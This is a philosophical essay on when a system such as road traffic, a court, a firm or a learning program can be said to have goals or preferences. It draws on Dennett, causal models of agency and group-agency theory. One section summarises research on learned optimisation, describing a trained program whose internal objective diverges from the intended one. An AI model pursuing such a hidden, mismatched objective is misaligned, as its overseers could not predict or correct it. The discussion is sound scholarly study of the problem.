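Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. They describe a *device* directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function that it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to work out how probable it is, given only the observed behaviour, that the system is an agent:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent)·P(agent) / [P(behaviour | agent)·P(agent) + P(behaviour | device)·P(device)]

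The probability of the behaviour is an average over many possible goals under "agent" and over many possible rules under "device". If simpler goals and rules get more weight, the comparison favours simpler explanations as well as those that fit the behaviour better. Orseau and colleagues illustrated the method with objects moving around a small grid.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an object always reaches the same square, even when we move the obstacles. The goal "reach that square" takes 10 bits to state, and the shortest rule listing the object's moves takes 30. If we start with even odds and give a description of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the odds become about a million to one (2²⁰) that the object is an agent. If the object instead moves left every time, a 5-bit rule describes its moves, and the odds are 32 to 1 against its being an agent, even if its goal would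 take only 10 bits to state.

The answer depends on which rules and goals we allow. A sufficiently general language for devices could describe a device that contains a goal and a program for pursuing it, using only a small, fixed number of extra bits. No amount of behaviour could then favour "agent" over "device" by more than that number of bits. The test therefore needs some prior restriction on what counts as a device. This argument is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards.

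MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, asked how much a utility function helps to predict behaviour. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single choice among n options, it works as follows:

1. Take a utility function U and calculate the expected utility of each option.
2. Predict that the system will choose option d with a probability proportional to exp(β·E[U | d]). When β is zero, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes nearly certain.
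3. Score the prediction by the average of log(predicted probability) − log(1/n) over what the system actually does, which compares it with a random guess.
4. Choose the β that gives the highest score. That score is the system's goal-directedness towards U.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit. One that does so nine times out of ten scores about 0.53, and one that ignores the cheese scores 0. A utility function also scores 0 if it is the same for every outcome or if the choice can't affect it, because it then makes all options equally likely.

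A tailor-made objective is harder to exclude. If U may depend on the action itself, we can define it to reward exactly what the system does, and any system that always acts the same way in the same situation will score perfectly. To use the measure, we must therefore specify which utility functions are allowed, or which features of the world a goal may concern.

The two methods would treat the road example differently. If we treat the traffic as making one choice among the six whole-number splits, from x1 = 0 to x1 = 5, the function z predicts the right split both before and after the city improves the second road. The traffic therefore gets the maximum score of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. But this score only compares z with random guessing. The agents-and-devices test would also compare z with the rule that travel times become equal. Because that rule is about as short as z, the test would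 give little reason to call the traffic an agent.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extend this work to groups in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, noting that earlier formal definitions covered only individual agents. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does, and they use this to compare how far different voting procedures turn voters into one agent. They call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the rest of the model. This excludes a stone that lies still whatever happens. It doesn't exclude assigning a constant utility function to something whose behaviour varies, so the requirement of successful prediction is still needed to rule that out.

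### Two observers, two patterns

Two people may find different patterns in the same behaviour. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both may get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call only one of the patterns real.

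Dennett accepts the same conclusion about people. Brown and Jones might interpret a woman called Ella differently, and each might predict her behaviour well over many years, even though they disagree about something as important as whether she will kill herself. Each treats his own failed predictions as noise. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because his interpreters make different predictions and there may still be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

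Abel and colleagues (2025) developed this into a general thesis in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Other researchers consider certain features essential to agency: having a boundary with one's surroundings, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system has any of these features depends on a frame of reference that the observer has to supply. On the roads, for example, we could draw the boundary around the drivers alone, or we could include a city council that adjusts tolls to reduce delays. If we included the council, the system's apparent objective might become total travel time instead of z.

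A defender of real patterns can accept all of this. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose a frame, we can still be wrong about the speed. Dennett similarly says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then works is an objective fact. Some frames may also be better than others. According to Geometry Matters, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues that the more complex an interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be.

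This defence may not identify a single governing preference. If two objectives predict the traffic about equally well but disagree about some cases, Dennett would say that both patterns are real, and he would have no further answer about which one the traffic prefers. The intentional stance excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed description of the traffic only because it assumes from the start that the system is roughly rational.

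### Whether a pattern does anything

The other objection is that a pattern can be real and useful without causing anything. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but keeping the needle from falling would not prevent the storm.

Dennett replies in a footnote to *Real Patterns* that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has thereby found a causal power, which we can test by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes. His example is a restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign, which will attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it. Changing the sign's colour or typeface affects the crowd much less than changing what it means to passers-by. He concludes that meaning and belief are the right level at which to explain the crowd, and that philosophers who deny this have taken their idea of causation from a few examples in physics and chemistry.

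The reply works for the sign because the owner can change the message and see what happens. But the barometer shows that a pattern can be predictive without having causal power. The reply is harder to apply to z, because the city can change z only by changing something else, such as the travel times, and drivers respond to travel times anyway. However, nobody can change a person's beliefs without changing something in that person's brain, and Dennett doesn't think that this deprives beliefs of causal power. Someone who agrees with him about beliefs but thinks that z has no causal power has to explain the difference.

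## The view that the objective is real when it has causal influence

Whether z has causal power depends on what we count as a cause. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An *intervention* is a change made to X from outside that affects Y only through X. A fall in air pressure, for example, moves a barometer's needle, but it isn't an intervention on the needle because it also brings a storm by a separate route. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, theories of this kind treat causes as a means of manipulating effects, and they are popular among social scientists and statisticians.

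An objective could pass this test. It would be a cause if changing it changed what the system does, and the right kind of cause if the system then did what the new objective required.

Interventions can also separate objectives that normally go together. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day, which keeps the light around them fairly constant. Oxygen supply and other things also vary with the light, so watching the plankton doesn't tell us which of these the behaviour regulates. If we shine lamps into the water and the plankton follow the artificial light, then constant light is their goal in Wright's sense, even if the behaviour evolved for another reason. Okasha thinks the real benefit is probably something that varies with light, such as safety from predators.

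### Nagel's tests and the marble

In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, Nagel (1977) looked for signs of a goal that don't require a mind. His behavioural tests are *plasticity* (reaching the same state from different starts or by different paths) and *persistence* (correcting for disturbances).

The standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it. Together these changes bring the water content back to about 90%.

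To exclude the marble in a bowl, which also passes both tests, Nagel required that independent variables govern the system, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries several versions of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each:

- If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the air temperature changes the length of the band and gravity doesn't depend on the temperature.
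- If two independent forces must restore the goal state, a steel pendulum hanging over a magnet passes.
- If those forces must also coordinate with each other, the blood fails, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the concentration of water.
- If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces, the blood fails again, because a healthy animal keeps the two in balance.

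Nagel's last version made an exception for a balance that the system itself produces. He had in mind the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. Once we disconnect the governor, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the balance came from how the parts were connected. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl also loses its tendency to return to the bottom if we smash the bowl. He thinks the approach fails because it tries to define goals without mentioning values.

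Traffic on the two roads has plasticity and persistence. But x1 alone determines both travel times, so the traffic, like the marble, fails the simplest independence requirement. If we add rain that slows only one of the roads, the traffic meets that requirement, but it would be strange if rain could give traffic a goal.

These tests vary a system's starting point and the disturbances it faces, but not the consequences of its behaviour, which someone with a goal would be expected to care about.

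### Whether the system would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that charges the most profitable price would charge a different one if its customers became more sensitive to price and it knew this. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to criticise Orseau and colleagues' agents-and-devices test, which considers only what a system actually does and so could mistake the rock for an agent.

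Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. We can then test the mouse in several ways:

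- Put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. Choosing left now gives a chance of 0.70, so a mouse that has learned of the change will go left.
- Leave the cheese mostly on the right, but make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four. Choosing left is again better, because it usually takes the mouse to the right.
- Hand out the cheese in a way that doesn't depend on where the mouse is. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, which suggests that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

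The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If we move the cheese in a single trial without warning, the mouse will go right as usual, but this doesn't count against its being an agent.

A thermostat on its own fails the test, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, together, as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

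The marble is harder to classify than the rock. If we reshape the bowl, the marble comes to rest at the new lowest point, so we could say that it adapted to a change in how its position affects its height. But if we leave the bowl alone and put a switch at the bottom that makes a hammer smash the marble, the marble will still roll there. It responds only to the slope beneath it, not to the consequences of its position.

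Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies a system's decisions and utilities under certain assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation, including after any intervention. Another is that only decisions adapt to their consequences in the way the method tests for. Anyone who accepts this second assumption and describes the traffic as a single variable that adapts in this way has already agreed to call that variable a decision. The theorem helps find the agents in a system that satisfies the assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether this kind of adaptation is enough for agency.

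### When several agents make one

An orchestra or a company contains many agents, and we may want to know whether the whole is also an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues developed their test of collective agency partly because they worry that simple AI systems might combine into an agent that nobody intended.

Like Kenton and colleagues, they give every ordinary variable a *mechanism*, the rule by which it depends on other variables. The mechanism of a decision is its policy. A mechanism counts as an agent with a certain utility function if it responds rationally to that function however we set all the other mechanisms. In most of their examples, responding rationally means choosing a policy that maximises expected utility, given everything else. A non-trivial agent's policy must also differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

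In their definition, a utility function scores outcomes and isn't another variable in the causal diagram. Suppose one person wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each person's utility were a separate variable, we should be able to change one without changing the other. But the two utilities are logically connected, so no intervention can change one alone.

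To move from the parts to the whole, Jørgensen and colleagues use *causal abstraction*, in which a simple model gives the same answers as a detailed one about what happens under matching interventions. It works as follows:

1. Match each variable in the simple model with a group of variables in the detailed model. The simple model can leave some detailed variables out.
2. Write a rule τ that turns the values of each group into a value of the matching simple variable.
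3. Write a rule ω that turns interventions on the detailed mechanisms into interventions on the simple ones.
4. Make an intervention y in the detailed model, work out what happens, and translate the result with τ. Then translate y with ω and work out what happens in the simple model. Both routes must give the same probabilities.

The last step has to work for every intervention that ω covers, and when nobody intervenes. The abstraction is *strong* if every setting of the simple model's mechanisms matches some intervention on the detailed model. A group is a collective agent if a valid simple model represents its joint behaviour as that of one agent.

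Their clearest example is an *actor-critic* program, a common design in machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its aim is accuracy. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part tries to maximise reward.

Suppose an action leads to a good or a bad state, and the program gets a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad state. Action A leads to the good state 20% of the time, and action B 70% of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for A and 0.66 for B, so the actor picks B. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the accurate predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor picks A. In both cases the actor and critic together do what a single agent trying to maximise reward would do.

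Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that one could describe the pair as a single agent. They also noted that modelling the critic as the only agent is a mistake, because we would then conclude that the program isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues justified the single-agent description by proving that a model with one reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the model with two parts. Their proof assumes that the critic's predictions are exactly right, which is often false while a real program is still learning.

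Two agents with the same aim don't necessarily form a single agent. Suppose two people each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If both choose 0, neither can gain by changing alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Modelling the pair as one agent therefore gives a false prediction, and the pair isn't a collective agent by this standard of rationality. The pair becomes a collective agent if each person chooses on the correct assumption that the other will adapt to that choice.

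Their Proposition 16 gives conditions under which no non-trivial agent can emerge. Suppose that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and consider a variable in it that might be an agent. The variable is not a non-trivial agent if both of these conditions hold:

- Every part that makes up the variable has an *independent mechanism*, meaning that its policy stays the same however we set the other mechanisms.
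- The simple model keeps all the detail in the variables that directly influence the possible agent, so that no two different detailed inputs look the same in the simple model.

The proof takes any two settings of the simple model's other mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting results from some intervention on the detailed model. The parts follow the same policies after both interventions, so the whole must also respond to each input in the same way. Its policy therefore never changes, which contradicts non-triviality.

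An example shows why the condition about detail matters. A machine opens a gate for red tokens and never for blue ones, and a simple model of it records only whether a token arrived. If people start using more red tokens, the machine will seem to have become more willing to open the gate, although its rule has not changed.

The proposition doesn't exclude the traffic, because drivers change their routes when travel times change. It might exclude a colony of insects that follow fixed inherited rules, unless we include the natural selection that produced those rules, as Kenton and colleagues include the thermostat's designers.

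### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well one-agent models work when they are only approximate. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the total from all five. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The interventions reduced each citizen's a by a small amount, as a tax or a campaign might.

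The detailed model found an equilibrium among all the citizens under each voting rule. The simple model had five agents, one for each country, with utilities of the same form, A·q − B·q² − D·Q². A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' utilities, using 1,000 simulated interventions. The researchers tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicted that pollution levels would stay the same after an intervention.

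They tried three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and each country chooses the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen picked by chance decides for the country.

| Voting rule | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Change in error |
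|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The result for VCG voting is partly true by construction. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a utility of exactly the form the simple model assumes, with A equal to the sum of the citizens' values of a. A VCG country is therefore a collective agent in this model, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median result is more informative, because no such calculation guaranteed it.

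In the random dictator simulations, the network had no information about who the dictator was, so it had to make one prediction for all the possible dictators. The result is easy to misread because, in each simulated vote, the country does exactly what one person wants and so resembles a single agent more closely than it does under median voting.

The experiment also has limits that affect all three rules. The voters are simulated, and the researchers chose the form of the countries' utilities. They assumed that the interventions would change A/B for each country but not D/B, which is known to be true only for VCG voting.

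The learned translation is an even bigger limitation. In the simple model's equilibrium, each country pollutes q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q. Any five pollution levels are therefore an equilibrium if we set each country's A/B to 2·(q + (D/B)·Q). The network could set these values using the preferences of all 1,000 citizens. A country that picked its pollution level from an arbitrary fixed table would also look like an agent if the network could learn the table. Low error is thus good evidence that the votes are predictable but weaker evidence that countries are pursuing goals. A stricter test would let each country's utility depend only on its own citizens.

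### A toll on the first road

To test z in the same way, suppose the city puts a toll on the first road, and drivers dislike the toll as much as 1 extra minute of travel. Drivers now compare 3 + x1 with 1 + 2·(5 − x1), so traffic settles at x1 = 8/3, or about 2.67. As with the earlier toll worth 3 minutes, z predicts this only after we add the toll to it, here as the term 1·x1, which changes its slope from 3·x1 − 9 to 3·x1 − 8.

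Other changes to the roads help to show which feature of z matters:

| Change | Slope of the revised z | Lowest value of the revised z | Where traffic settles (x1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3·x1 − 9 | 16.5 | 3 |
| Toll worth 1 minute on the first road | 3·x1 − 8 | 19.33 | 8/3 |
| Repairs that make the second road 1 minute quicker | 3·x1 − 8 | 14.33 | 8/3 |
| Tolls worth 1 minute on both roads | 3·x1 − 9 | 21.5 | 3 |

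Tolls on both roads raise z by 5 at every split, and the traffic stays where it was. The toll on the first road and the repairs to the second give z very different values but the same slope, and both move the traffic to the same place. So the value of z has no effect on the traffic. Its slope does seem to, because every change to the slope in the table moves the traffic to the split that minimises the new z.

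The traffic even seems to be a non-trivial agent by Jørgensen and colleagues' definition. We can build a model with a single decision, x1, which responds to the two roads' travel-time curves by minimising z. The model gives the right split whenever each road's travel time rises with its own traffic, and the split differs between some pairs of roads. It has to include the whole curves because z can't be calculated from only the times that drivers experience.

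But the slope of z is just the difference in cost that drivers already compare. In the actor-critic program, the reward is a separate event, so we can change it on its own and follow the effects through the critic's predictions to the actor's choice. We can't do the same with z on the roads, because no part of that system keeps track of it.

We can change z only by changing what drivers compare, but this doesn't settle whether z is a cause, since we can't change a person's beliefs without changing their brain either. We learn more by changing the consequences of the split. Suppose the city promises every driver a tax refund worth an hour's driving if x1 stays below 2. The refund would leave everyone better off, even with the longer journeys. But no single driver has enough effect on the traffic to change whether the city pays, so drivers on the slower second road would still save time by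 switching. x1 would return to 3, and the refund would make no difference to where the traffic settles, just as the hammer makes no difference to where the marble settles.

A defender of z can say that the traffic wants a low z and doesn't care about refunds. That is consistent, since an agent needn't care about the welfare of its parts. But then we can give the traffic a new "want" only by changing what each driver gains or loses from choosing a road. We could influence a committee more directly, by persuading its members that a different result would be better for everyone and letting them vote for it.

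### Whether the parts already do all the causing

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed a general argument that higher-level properties can't be causes if something at a lower level is already enough to produce the effect. He was mainly concerned with minds, and List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, explain his argument with an experiment on monkeys. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a region of the brain that encodes plans to reach for things. From the neurons' average firing rates, their program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy. Many different patterns of individual firing can produce the same average, so many patterns can realise the same intention. Kim's argument then goes as follows:

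1. The monkey's movement has a physical cause that is sufficient for it, namely the particular pattern in which its neurons fired.
2. The intention depends on this pattern, in the sense that the intention can't differ unless something physical differs. But it isn't identical to the pattern, because other patterns could have realised it.
3. According to the *exclusion principle*, if one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that depends on it in this way can cause the same effect.
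4. Therefore the intention didn't cause the movement.

*What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains that Kim assumed mental causes exist, and so rejected the view that they are something over and above physical causes. Applied to the roads, his argument is that the travel times and the drivers' choices are enough to produce the split, so z either adds nothing or is another name for something they already include.

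The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. He imagined a pigeon, Sophie, that has learned to peck only at red targets and pecks at a scarlet one. The post *Proportionality* (2021) sets out Yablo's claim that the target's being red caused the peck and its being scarlet didn't, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. A cause is *proportional* to its effect if it has neither too much detail nor too little. On this view, the exact firing pattern is like scarlet and the intention is like red.

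List and Menzies make the idea more precise. F makes a difference to G if both of these are true in all relevantly similar situations:

- whenever F is present, G is present;
- whenever F is absent, G is absent.

For example, suppose that a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking exactly 150 mg didn't, because 200 mg would also have worked, and neither did taking more than 50 mg, because 100 mg would have failed.

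They conclude that whether the exclusion principle holds depends on the system, so it isn't a truth of logic. The higher-level cause can even exclude the lower-level one, when the effect would have occurred however the higher-level cause was realised. If the monkey would have made the same movement with a slightly different firing pattern, then its intention, not the exact pattern, caused the movement.

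This reply strengthens the case that z has causal influence. The traffic moved to x1 = 8/3 both when the city put a toll on the first road and when it repaired the second. If either change could have happened instead of the other, neither is a proportional cause of the new split. A proportional cause would be something the two changes share, such as the first road becoming 1 minute less attractive relative to the second, which is exactly the change in the slope of z. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, agree that the reply, if correct, extends from mental causes to those that the other special sciences study, which would include economics.

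Other philosophers are divided about how much the reply achieves. Beebee is fairly confident that some defence along these lines succeeds, and thinks Woodward's version is the most likely to. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a review of the debate, points out that the reply doesn't answer every form of Kim's argument. Someone could accept that the firing pattern isn't what made the difference and still insist that the pattern was sufficient for the movement, so the intention contributed nothing. Woodward's later position is also weaker than Yablo's, since he holds that proportionality permits us to use higher-level variables but doesn't require us to prefer them.

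The same review describes a problem similar to that of trivial objectives made to fit any behaviour. Sophie would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her brain. "A red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" therefore seems more proportional to the peck than "a red target", although it is a much worse explanation. One proposed solution is to allow only *natural* properties, those that reflect real divisions in the world. We would then need to know whether z is natural before we could use proportionality to show that it is a cause. The difference in cost between the two roads is a much safer candidate, since every driver responds to it.

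We can also infer very little about preferences from proportionality. The target's redness caused Sophie to peck, but neither she nor the target has redness as an aim. If the slope of z causes the split in the same way, z has causal influence through its slope, but we still need another reason to say that the traffic prefers a low z.

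## The view that a preference requires a unified agent

Several philosophers think that an objective isn't a preference unless something holds it, even if the objective has causal influence. The holder may be the whole system or something inside it, but these philosophers disagree about what can be a holder.

### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle compares three ways of talking about thirst. Someone who says "I am thirsty" after a day without water is reporting a real desire. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty", but only because French speakers use it that way. A gardener may call a lawn thirsty when it needs watering.

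Philosophers use *intentionality* for the way a thought or desire is about something. In Searle's terms, the person's thirst has *intrinsic* intentionality, while the sentence has *derived* intentionality. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he held that the meaning of language rests on the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain. The lawn has neither kind, only *as-if intentionality*, which Searle doesn't regard as real intentionality, even in a weak form.

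Searle argues that anyone who gives up this distinction will have to credit everything with a mind. Water running downhill, for example, behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were cleverly picking the easiest route. Dennett, who gave up the distinction, would presumably put water very low on his scale.

Searle held that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Traffic fails this test, but so do companies and courts. Searle held that a group's shared intentions exist in the minds of its members. His test also doesn't depend on how a system is organised, so someone who thinks that a court can prefer something and a traffic jam can't will need a different test.

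### A ship that steers by a map

Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, looks for the difference in how a system handles information. She imagines a ship whose crew members follow simple scripts, such as looking after one piece of equipment or passing on one reading. Not even the captain has a plan for the whole ship. It still steers itself, in a repeating cycle:

1. The crew take sightings and instrument readings.
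2. They use these to plot the ship's position on a map.
3. The officers compare the position with the destination and choose a direction.
4. They send out commands, and the crew set the sails and rudder.
5. The ship moves, and the next readings show the result.

The map could be a sheet of paper or a database spread over several computers. Either way, it combines new information from all over the ship with what it already contains, so that a single plan can guide every part. Ismael calls this *self-governance*.

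In *self-organisation*, the parts produce order without pooling their information. If we cut a hydra, a small freshwater animal, in half, the top half grows a new tail and the bottom half grows a new head. The cells produce chemicals whose concentration varies along the body, and the local concentration switches genes on or off in each cell, so no part of either half needs to know what is missing.

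Information about the whole reaches the parts in such a system. On the two roads, a driver's delay depends on how many others chose the same road. But the delay affects the driver's choice directly, and nobody adds up the traffic, compares it with a target and works out a plan. Ismael lists traffic systems and free markets as examples of self-organisation. She says that it may be useful to describe them as having intentions, but that we shouldn't take the description literally.

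One benefit of self-governance is flexibility. A ship's officers who hear that a port has closed can change course at once, even though the sea around them has not changed. A self-organising system also responds to its surroundings, but how it responds is fixed or changes slowly. This helps explain why the promised tax refund did not affect the traffic in the earlier example. No part of the system could use both the promise and the current split to plan a better split.

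Self-governance also gives outsiders a single place to intervene. If a legislature wants Walmart to stop selling bullets, it can order the head office to remove them instead of going to every shop. Traffic has no head office, so a city has to change the conditions drivers face on the roads.

Markets may be more flexible than this contrast suggests. *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?*, a forum post that uses the market to test theories of agency, points out that a market changes direction when it is blocked. If a government caps the price of petrol, for example, people may end up spending time in queues instead of spending more money. Ismael could reply that each buyer and seller finds a separate way round the cap. That seems right, but it means we have to look inside a system to tell whether it governs itself. She concedes something similar in a footnote, saying that complex behaviour can't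 serve as a positive test because we have no neutral way to measure the complexity of what the system responds to.

Ismael's account also leaves open whose goal a system is pursuing. One of her examples of self-governance is a missile that navigates by GPS, but presumably a person chose its target. She describes self-governance as at best a precursor to human intentionality, which also involves language, culture and perhaps consciousness.

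### Objectives inside and outside a system

In machine learning, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction for computer programs. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective, and explicitly represents that objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser in this sense because its designer did the searching.

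"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the objective that a program uses in its own search, its *mesa-objective*, from its *behavioural objective*, which an observer would recover by perfect inverse reinforcement learning. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, though it may be trivial.

Suppose we train a program to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then fit its behaviour equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may go to the doors or to the red objects, depending on the objective it uses internally. We couldn't have identified that objective from its success in the first maze.

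In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger contrasts this definition with Dennett's intentional stance, on which all that matters is how well an objective predicts behaviour. The represented objective won't always be the better predictor. If a program searches through plans using a mistaken model of the world, it will choose plans that score well only in the model. But someone who knows how the program works can anticipate that failure, unlike someone who has only watched it succeed.

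By this definition, z is a behavioural objective of the traffic and not a represented one. z falls as drivers switch roads a few at a time, much as a learning algorithm reduces a program's errors in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues do count learning algorithms as optimisers. But drivers compare only t1 and t2, and nothing on the roads calculates z or compares one split with another.

The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because a program can also go downhill using a formula for the slope, without calculating the height. Evolution blurs it too. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as an optimiser that selects organisms for genetic fitness, but it is hard to say where nature explicitly represents fitness. They offer this only as an analogy, and say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

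### Three judges

A court may qualify as an agent for a different reason, which is that it has to give consistent answers on behalf of people who disagree. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from legal scholars. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The judges vote as follows:

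| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The judges find by majority vote that there was a valid contract and that the defendant breached it, but also that the defendant isn't liable. These verdicts are inconsistent, even though each judge's own answers are consistent. List and Pettit call this problem the *discursive dilemma*.

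The court could vote only on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it, and derive liability from those answers. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Or it could vote only on liability and find the defendant not liable. But if it also had to state its view on the contract and the breach, it would have to reject something that most of the judges believe.

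A group can even adopt a policy that every member rejects. Three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so the group would make the sacrifice if it reasoned from the majority view on each one.

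A cleverer way of counting votes won't solve the problem. List and Pettit prove a general impossibility theorem, and the table is enough to show why it holds for three judges:

1. Suppose that the court's rule can handle any consistent set of votes and treats all judges alike and all statements alike. Whether the court accepts a statement then depends only on how many judges accept it.
2. "The contract was valid", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have two supporters.
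3. The court must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three.
4. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all and still has to answer every question, it must say that there was no contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which is also a contradiction.

A group that wants to answer connected questions consistently must therefore sometimes overrule its majority on one of them. The problem may emerge gradually. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes will limit what it can consistently decide, whatever most members prefer.

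Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with avowed purposes will face this dilemma and has to resolve it by reasoning as a group. He thinks that groups that do so are intentional subjects. List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, likewise argue that group agents really exist over and above their members. They also hold that explanations of the social world should essentially be about individuals. According to a review also titled *Group Agency*, the book's main philosophical interest lies in the tension between these claims.

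In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit also says that such a group must be able to act flexibly as its goals require. Its members must follow the guidance of an authorised spokesperson, or of a "constructed voice" such as voting procedures might produce. The group can then make commitments and keep them.

A firm can meet these conditions. Its board can adopt a budget, notice that it conflicts with an earlier promise to customers, and revise one or the other. Its directors can sign a contract that binds the firm even if most employees dislike it. Nobody can make a promise on behalf of a market, and a market has no procedure for forming a view that its members then treat as the market's own. But a company whose divisions set their own prices and never consulted one another would be closer to a market than to a court.

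The dilemma supports only part of this argument. It shows that a group's judgements can't always match those of its majority. But a simple vote-counting program could derive the court's answer on liability from the other two votes, and few people would say that this made the court an agent. The traffic also settles at a split that no driver chose. The firm is different because its members accept the group's decisions, act on them and revise them when they conflict with one another.

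### Parts that share a fate

Okasha's condition of unity of purpose depends mainly on the interests of the parts. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), an organism meets the condition only if its traits serve a single purpose, the organism's own fitness. Organisms usually come close to this because most of their genes can reach the next generation only through the organism's offspring, and each has about the same chance of doing so. A gene therefore normally spreads by helping the whole organism to reproduce.

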